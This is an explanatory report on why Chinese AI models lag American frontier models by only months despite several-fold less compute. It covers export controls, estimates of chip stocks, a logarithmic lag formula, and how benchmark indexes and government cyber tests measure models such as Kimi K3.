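# Why Chinese AI models trail American ones by less than the gap in computing power suggests

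## The compute gap and the capability gap

A few American companies make the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their closest competitors are Chinese. By recent estimates, the United States has seven to nine times as much computing power for AI as China, yet the best Chinese models have mostly trailed the best American ones by months. Developers spend most of their money on computing power, so the lag looks surprisingly short.

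The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Their Chinese counterparts include the internet companies Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance and Baidu, and the younger firms DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

The two groups also release their models differently. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. However, OpenAI has released an open-weight model, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed.

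### What developers need compute for

Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, working together by the thousand in data centres. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) lists three uses for compute: training, experiments and deployment at scale. Training has two stages.

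Pre-training comes first and produces the raw model. The model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answer more likely. Researchers measure this work in arithmetic operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, about eleven times as many.

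A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Further training, called post-training, makes it useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward responses that people or other models rate highly, and train it on tasks that software can grade, such as programming problems. This last method takes a lot of computing power because the model has to produce a great many attempts, most of which improve it little.

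More chips also let a developer run more experiments at once. Before it commits months of work to a large training run, its researchers try out ideas on smaller models, and many of the ideas fail. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that AI systems now do some of the research themselves, so more compute adds research labor as well as experiments.

Answering users draws on the same stock of chips, so a developer with a popular product and too little hardware has to ration something. According to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026), reports surfaced in China in November 2026 that DeepSeek had begun cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who do not pay.

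### Why Chinese developers have less of it

The United States banned the export of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. American Compass' *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder*, an advocacy piece against loosening the ban, describes the aim as the largest possible lead in total computing power. A ban on chips alone would encourage China to make its own, so since 2022 the United States has also worked with allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to keep chipmaking equipment out of Chinese factories, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

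Chinese AI chips are weaker than American ones, and there are not many of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer, and projects that they will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, puts the current gap at five to eight times and cites an estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 amounts to only 1 or 2% of American capacity.

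Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees and has said that China is "right behind us", though his remark should be treated with caution because he wants to sell chips there. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman find some support for it, since Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on a range of measures. That is hard to reconcile with the Council's account of a widening gap. But they also report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, which suggests that domestic chips don't yet work as well.

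Chinese companies use Nvidia chips that arrived before the ban, chip models that Washington has allowed at one time or another, and chips that never entered China. For years, a Chinese company could legally rent a chip over the internet that it could not legally import, provided the chip was in a third country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described this loophole in May, along with a bill in Congress that would redefine "exports" to include remote access. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August an American agency was mapping the rentals, prompted by the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

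The government acted in November without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule that BIS (2026) presented as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers from this requirement. It took effect on 19 November 2026.

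Kyle Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives in written testimony in April 2026 that limited capital, as well as export controls, constrains Chinese developers, especially start-ups. Alibaba, one of the richest Chinese developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without export controls, Chinese developers would probably still own fewer chips than American developers, though nobody can say how many fewer.

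### Nine to one, or seven, or three

Estimates of the gap in computing power vary. Parrack puts the American advantage over China at 9 to 1, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts it at roughly 7 to 1. Because chips differ so much in computing power, a fair total needs a common unit, such as the B300 equivalent, which expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia B300s with the same processing throughput.

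The size of the compute gap depends on the unit used to measure it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. This count treats weak and strong chips alike, and CSIS notes that the gap in computing power is larger.

None of these figures is exact, because companies rarely disclose how many chips they own and smuggled chips don't appear in anyone's accounts. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, senators pressed Huang on how many Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines the questions that remained unanswered.

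The size of the compute gap also depends on whether one assigns each chip to the country where it is located or to the country of the company using it. The second method adds the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad to China's total, which by itself narrows the gap. The larger that rented share is, the more Chinese developers stand to lose from the November rule.

The gap probably also looks smaller when measured by memory bandwidth instead of processing power. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units. A model writes an answer one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory but does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so the processing units are idle much of the time. In pre-training, the chip handles many fragments together, so each fetch supports far more arithmetic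 and raw processing power tends to be the limit.

Some of the chips in Chinese hands lag less in memory bandwidth than in processing power, partly because American limits mainly targeted the latter. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, was slow at arithmetic but had high memory bandwidth, and Washington blocked it only in April 2025, as Feith notes. Older chips can also be competitive at serving users. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, compared Nvidia's H200 with the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, and found them nearly equal on many serving workloads. Blackwell's advantage reached fivefold on the serving workloads that suit it best and was about 1.5 times in training.

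A ratio of processing power is the better guide to the American advantage in pre-training. The advantage may be smaller in serving users and in post-training where the model generates long attempts at a task. Such ratios don't show how each developer divides its chips among these uses, and a company with hundreds of millions of users must set many aside for serving.

### A lag of months

Capability is harder to measure than computing power because it has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by Epoch AI, statistically combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, into a single scale. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. On this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months,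 with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

This backward-looking gap measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, can be longer or shorter, and nobody can observe it until the follower gets there.

Epoch's seven-month average uses data up to December 2025. For 2026, its nearest figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, and by 8 points on the index. This is a fair proxy for the gap between China and America, at least for the spring, because Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, ahead of both Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, at 150.2, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b from August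 2025, at 140.8. The drop from seven months to four does not show that the gap has nearly halved, because the two figures compare different groups of models and the later period is short.

Kimi K2.6 also shows why any lag counted in months is unreliable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025, which put the Chinese model about five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. Because the frontier moves in jumps, the lag will look smaller just before a big release than just after it.

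More recent estimates of the American lead are longer than four months. Wang, in Freedom Frequency, put it at six to nine months in November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements from an index, but The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is consistent with them. It describes the American government and American developers clamping down on both chips and distillation. Most informed estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine months.

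### The puzzle

The mismatch is starker between some individual models than in the averages. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 in Epoch AI's data. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with an estimated one eighty-sixth of the training compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, since less than a month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 scored higher with perhaps an eighth as much. Even among American models, then, more compute does not reliably mean a higher score.

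There are six main candidate explanations for why Chinese developers trail by months rather than years despite having much less compute, and more than one could be true.

- The lag may be what ordinary returns to compute predict, because each tenfold increase buys a limited improvement and better methods soon let a smaller developer reach the same level with less hardware.
- Benchmarks may flatter Chinese models, so that the real gap is wider than the measured one.
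- Know-how may spread so quickly that no American developer has an algorithmic moat, meaning a lasting lead that rests on methods rivals cannot find or copy quickly.
- Scarcity may have taught Chinese developers to do more with each chip, and even IFP, which favours strict controls, conceded in October 2025 that DeepSeek had shown it could match its American competitors in efficiency.
- Distillation may let Chinese developers take a short cut through their rivals' work, a practice that Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, wants the government to help stop.
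- Progress may now depend less on new research ideas, which take many costly experiments to find, than on patient engineering work that a capable staff can do with fewer chips.

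## The view that compute explains most of the lag

The gap in computing power may largely explain why Chinese models trail American ones by only months. Frontier developers add computing power so quickly that a rival with a tenth as much today has what they had a year or two ago, and the rival can also use what the field has learned since. On this view, a tenfold gap in computing power should put Chinese developers about a year behind, and the observed lag is only somewhat shorter.

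### From a compute ratio to a lag

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data it is used with. If a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with a third of the arithmetic, the developer's effective compute triples without any new chips. If the leader's compute grows fourfold each year and its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones precisely.

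Now suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses the same methods. Its effective compute is a tenth of the leader's, so its lag is the time the leader took to grow tenfold. In general, let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let g be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. Over t years the leader grows by g multiplied by itself t times, and the follower stands where the leader stood when that product equals R. Solving for t gives

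lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With R = 10 and g = 12, the lag is 2.30 / 2.48, or 0.93 years, which is about 11 months.

Growth in hardware alone would give a lag of 20 months. The lag is shorter because the follower applies today's methods to its small stock of chips, whereas the leader had only older methods when its own stock was that small. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the gap in computing power, doubling the American advantage from tenfold to twentyfold adds only a little more than three months.

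The formula can also convert a lag into an effective compute ratio. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month average lag implies a ratio of about 4.3, and a five-month lag, like that of Kimi K2.6 behind Gemini 3 Pro, implies about 2.8. If the true ratio is 10, Chinese developers are doing as well as they would with roughly two to four times their actual compute. Ordinary returns to compute don't explain this extra factor, which falls to about 1.5 if the lag is really nine months, the top of the recent estimates.

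The answer depends heavily on g, as the table shows.

| Yearly growth of effective compute (g) | Lag in months if R = 6 | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 18 | Leftover factor if R = 10 and the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 32 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 1.6 |

For the same R, faster shared progress shortens the lag in months because the leader passed the follower's current level more recently. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute, so a short lag during rapid progress can go with a large difference in what the two sides' models can do.

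A different choice of g explains why some observers find the Chinese record much more impressive. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) carries an account by Azhar and Petrovic, who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. They put China's deployable compute at an eighth of America's and estimated that scaling laws, the empirical rules linking a model's performance to its compute, predict a lag of more than two years. They observed a lag of six to eight months, so they concluded that Chinese developers got four to seven times the expected capability from each unit of compute.

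With R = 8, the formula gives a lag of two to three years only if g is between 2 and 2.8. That is a plausible growth rate for hardware alone, but it includes almost no improvement in methods. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the expected lag falls to 12–14 months and the leftover factor falls to between 2 and 3. In that case, much of the efficiency that Azhar and Petrovic credit to Chinese developers is progress that American developers made too.

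The assumption of identical methods, by contrast, makes the predicted lag too short. At the illustrative growth rates, each month that Chinese developers are late in adopting new methods adds a little under half a month to the predicted lag. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), even a developer that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them. A three-month delay raises the leftover factor for a seven-month lag from 2.3 to about 3.1.

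### Where Chinese compute comes from

The other uncertain number is R. The most detailed public count of China's chips is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Its unit is the H100 equivalent, based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. Nvidia's B200, which is closely related to the B300, counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents.

| Source of compute | Estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
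|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable of these because it is supported by company filings. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents. But H20s have high memory bandwidth, which helps in serving users, so China's capacity to serve users is larger than the table suggests.

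Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents from Chinese companies, but many of its chips may have been made outside China. In the RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the researcher Lennart Heim describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC broke export rules by making about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for a company acting on Huawei's behalf. Heim estimated that they were equivalent to about a million H100s. The US tightened the rules in January 2025, so Huawei can't count on a second supply of that size.

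Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated their number in two ways. The first method started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It discounted them for false or overstated claims, then scaled the result up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The methods gave 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents respectively, and the combined estimate was 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure mainly because Epoch AI assumed that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

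Remote access is the largest item and the least certain. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle operates with ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's compute. An increase of that size would cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 10 to about 6, and the predicted lag from 11 months to 9.

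Chips rented abroad probably belong in R, at least for the period before the American rule of November 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese developers could use such chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances.

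ChinaTalk compares its total with an estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. If American companies could use all the computing power that China does not, R would be about 6, with a range from 3 to 10. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's higher one barely changes this result. At R = 6 and g = 12, the predicted lag is 9 months, so a seven-month lag would leave only a factor of 1.4 unexplained.

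In the second half of the ChinaTalk analysis, Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how many chips China would need to train and serve its models. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because his figure depends heavily on an assumption about how much of the chips' capacity is used. He calculated a minimum of about 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumed that the whole fleet runs at 20% of its capacity. If he had assumed 40%, his estimate would have been 1.4 million, and R would be about 13.

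### One company and one training run

A model's capability depends on the compute that one developer puts into it, which is only part of a country's total. The ratio of American to Chinese compute for individual models can therefore differ a good deal from the national ratio.

American compute is spread over many owners and uses. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. Google, which probably had the most compute of any American company, had about 15% of the world total and did not use all of it for AI, while OpenAI had 5–10%. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, which also rent to many other customers. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports one estimate that OpenAI has about as much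 compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If Chinese companies pooled their chips, they could in principle match a leading American developer.

Chinese companies have not pooled their computing power. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, a fifteenth of Google's share, and a ratio of 15 predicts a lag of 13 months. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Because each country's compute is divided among companies, the gap between individual developers is larger than the national gap in some cases and smaller in others.

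American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a Chinese developer can partly catch up by using a larger fraction of its own. Heim compares compute to factories. A company with one production line can still make as good a flagship product as a competitor with ten, though it can't make as many or try out as many new designs. If an American developer puts 5% of its compute into its main training run and a Chinese developer with a tenth as much compute puts in 20%, the ratio for that run is 2.5 instead of 10. The formula then predicts a lag of between four and five months.

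Chinese developers seem to have room for this, because their training runs use little of the national stock of chips. Corvino's estimate includes a dedicated training cluster of about 128,000 H100 equivalents, less than 5% of the national total of 2.8 million. Releasing open weights also lets other companies serve some of the users. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American infrastructure being used this way.

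However, Chinese companies also have many users to serve, which leaves less compute for training than the factory comparison suggests. According to the account in Huxiu, over half of China's compute goes to serving consumers and businesses. It estimates that this load reached nine quadrillion tokens (fragments of text) a month in February 2026, more than twice that of the main Western suppliers.

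Estimates for individual models give little sign that Chinese developers have narrowed the ratio in their main training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's o1, the model R1 came closest to matching, is a speculative 4 × 10²⁵. That ratio of 10 is close to the ratio of 11 between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. A few pairs of models can't settle the matter, especially when the American figures are guesses, but they suggest that the leftover factor remains when one compares training runs instead of countries.

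### Why the ratio could matter more later

Many who think compute is decisive expected a small lag. Heim wrote in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They did not do so on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the factory comparison shows how a small producer can compete, but not how close it will get. Heim's larger argument was that the best single model is the wrong thing to watch, because a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many AI "employees", in drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself, even if both countries' models are equally good.

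Heim also expected the hardware gap to become harder to work around as training runs grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which would use more energy and make it harder to divide up the work. Epoch AI concluded that Huawei would not close the gap this decade even if it kept to its roadmap and China's memory makers met their expansion targets.

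The AI Futures Project's scenario has China three to six months behind through 2028, a short lag that it attributes to China concentrating its compute. It assumes that China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15–20%. With that ratio of 1.5 to 2, the formula at g = 12 gives a lag of only two to three months, so the American lead in the scenario is, if anything, longer than the formula implies. But the concentration starts in 2026 in the scenario, and as of December the leading Chinese models still come from competing companies.

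The AI Futures Project also doubts that China could make up for fewer chips with more researchers. In the group's own forecasting model, multiplying the research workforce by a thousand, and making every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25 times, because the researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Having two to four times as many researchers would therefore help China little. However, nobody has observed anything like the 25-fold speedup in the model.

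Anthropic makes the strongest claim for compute. It argues that better algorithms multiply compute but can't replace it, and that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off China's access to smuggled chips, offshore data centres and distillation. It cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times China's compute. At g = 12, a ratio of 11 gives a lag of just under 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. A lag of 24 months would require a ratio of 144.

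The lag could also reach the upper part of the range if Chinese developers were as far behind in methods as in everything else. Only growth in hardware would then count in the formula, and a ratio of 11 would mean a lag of 21 months. The longer lead that Anthropic describes therefore depends on American developers keeping both their methods and their chips to themselves.

The ratio may also be about to rise. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. The overall ratio would take time to rise that far because older chips still make up part of each country's stock. If it reached that range, the formula would predict a lag of 15 to 19 months.

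Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 would instead cut America's advantage in new chips to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, leaving a lag of at most nine months. CFR estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Semafor reported in December 2025 that the Commerce Department would allow H200 exports, but ChinaTalk later left pending orders out of its count because they seemed to be held up in the regulatory process.

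A widening compute ratio would first affect the forward-looking gap, because that gap depends on the follower's own growth, while the backward-looking gap given by the formula depends on the leader's past growth. If Chinese compute only doubles each year while shared methods still improve threefold, a developer with a backward-looking gap of 11 months will need 15 months to reach today's frontier.

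### The asymmetry test

According to Epoch AI, more efficient methods can offset a lack of compute only if they help developers with little compute more than those with a lot. If a new training technique doubles what everyone gets from a chip, both sides' effective compute doubles and a tenfold gap remains tenfold. If it triples the follower's effective compute but only doubles the leader's, the gap shrinks to about 6.7-fold.

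By this test, clever research is not enough. A shortage of compute may push a developer to try risky ideas for using less of it, but the leaders can adopt whatever works, and more easily if a Chinese company publishes its model. Some innovations even favour the leaders. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings larger gains with more compute, so developers with more chips benefit more from it.

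American and Chinese labs can also copy each other's methods. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps the follower enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute. It notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they could adopt finished methods.

Distillation passes the test more easily, because a follower can train on the outputs of a stronger model and the leader has none to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation could offset a severalfold gap in computing power but not a tenfold one. The formula already accounts for a lag of most of a year, so distillation would only have to make up the remaining factor of two to four to explain a lag of months.

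## The view that benchmarks make the gap look too small

The leftover factor of two to four depends on a measured lag of five to seven months, which may be wrong. If Chinese models really trail by nine or ten months, there is little left to explain. On one popular index, however, a Chinese model was only six weeks behind in July 2026. If that figure were right, and the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, Chinese developers would be performing as if they had seven times their actual compute.

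Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability for several reasons. Test questions may end up in its training data. Its developer may train it on tasks that closely resemble the test, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. The developer may also publish only the results that look good. American developers have the same incentives, so these practices hide a gap only if Chinese developers take them further. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight models are tuned to benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones, and warns that its own index could therefore understate the gap.

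### How the indexes work

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the test can't tell them apart. The paper describes the method behind the ECI, which can compare even models that never took the same test.

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The ECI treats each model as a student and each benchmark as a question. Every benchmark gets a difficulty D, which is the ability at which a model should score 50%, and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise around that point. For a model with ability C,

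expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-5, whose ability is 150, should score 50%, and a model at 160 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.3, the stronger model should score 95%, so the test would separate the two much better. But that steeper test would be no use for comparing a model at 170 with one at 180, since both would score over 99%.

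Epoch AI observes only the models' benchmark scores. A program searches for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce those scores, and Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. People choose which benchmarks to include but don't set the weights by hand. A model that excels at one kind of work can still get a low overall score. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an overall score, which can change as new results arrive.

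The Intelligence Index, published by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of test scores. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each category counts for a quarter of the total, and each test for 5 to 15%. A ten-point gain on a test counts the same whether the test is easy or hard. The company replaces tests as models master them, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. It therefore launched a second scale in October 2026, the Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate, like the ECI.

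### Five measurements of one model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.6. Moonshot published its results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of those American models had been out for seven weeks.

Moonshot AI concedes in *Kimi K3* that its model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that 24 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose tested vision or agentic work, while none tested long documents, cybersecurity, or serious mathematics.

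Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, third behind the same two American models. To convert the score into a lag, scaling01 found the American frontier models that scored just below and just above K3. The frontier must have passed K3's level between their release dates, which gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

The ECI had no score for K3 yet, so scaling01 estimated one in two ways. Converting from the Intelligence Index gave 158.3. Calculating it from the individual benchmark results then available gave 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. The second figure puts K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

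K3 did worse in hard mathematics. It scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems. The Decoder reports that on the hardest tier K3 scored about 39%, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%.

All of these lags are backward-looking. To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners on 7 April 2026 and which has an estimated ECI of 161. If the best Chinese models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, with a 90% range of 9 to 14 months. The separate, steeper trends for Moonshot and Z.ai give a little under nine months.

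The last measurement came in December, when Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to find the first closed model that matched each open-weight model. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released. The table shows the five results and the factor each would leave unexplained.

| Measurement of Kimi K3 | Lag in months | Leftover factor if R = 10 and g = 12 |
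|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 | 7.2–7.8 |
| Progress Index | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| ECI (estimated) | 4.4–5.3 | 3.3–4.0 |
| FrontierMath | over 7 | under 2.4 |
| Forward-looking, against Mythos Preview | about 11 | the formula does not apply |

scaling01 trusts the ECI most. Agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index in July, by the same analyst's count, so it is better read as a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. The two indexes even imply different futures. If past trends continue, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index and never do so on the ECI.

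However, the Progress Index uses the same kind of statistics as the ECI and still gives a shorter lag, so the choice of tests must matter as well as the way of combining them. The ECI estimate for K3 draws on tests of competition and research mathematics, science questions, factual recall and chess puzzles, but not ordinary programming. That selection may put K3 at a disadvantage as much as Moonshot's favoured it. K3 was at the frontier in building web pages and writing code for AI chips but more than half a year behind in mathematics, so any single figure for its lag is an average over subjects.

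### A test by two governments

Cybersecurity was one of the subjects missing from Moonshot's list. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3 on it and published preliminary results a week after the launch.

One test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit for each stage it completes. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

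The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 got to step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

These gaps look much larger than a lag of six weeks would suggest, although the results don't translate into months. Secret questions can't explain the ExploitBench result either, because that benchmark is public. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' full ability rather than what the public can get from them. UK AISI / CAISI caution that K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, and that nobody was defending the simulated network.

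The trend is more favourable to open-weight developers, whose leading models are mostly Chinese. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that a separate AISI analysis found the gap in cyber capabilities between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during 2026.

### Private and public tests

If developers tune their models to known tests, the gap should be wider on tests they can't see. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, checked this for open-weight models. It divided each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, so each counted as a gap of 4.3 months.

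Across about 110 such gaps, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference for the period since mid-2024. With a tenfold compute gap and twelvefold yearly growth, a lag of 8 to 10 months leaves a factor of only 1.3 to 1.9 unexplained. If the private benchmarks are accurate, most of the puzzle arises because public benchmarks understate the lag.

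There are good reasons to think that 8 to 10 months is too long, though.

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise to store nothing, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. The problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis launched an index in August 2026 of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves.
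- Some of the private benchmarks aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests exposed questions whenever they ran a closed model over the internet. Any benefit went to the closed models.
- The private and public groups cover different subjects. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category are private, so some of what looks like an effect of secrecy may be a Chinese weakness in reasoning.
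- The clock assigns an old gap to whichever model finally closes it. Kimi K2.5 received a gap of about ten months at one threshold, although it was closer to the frontier than that.
- Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky early score.

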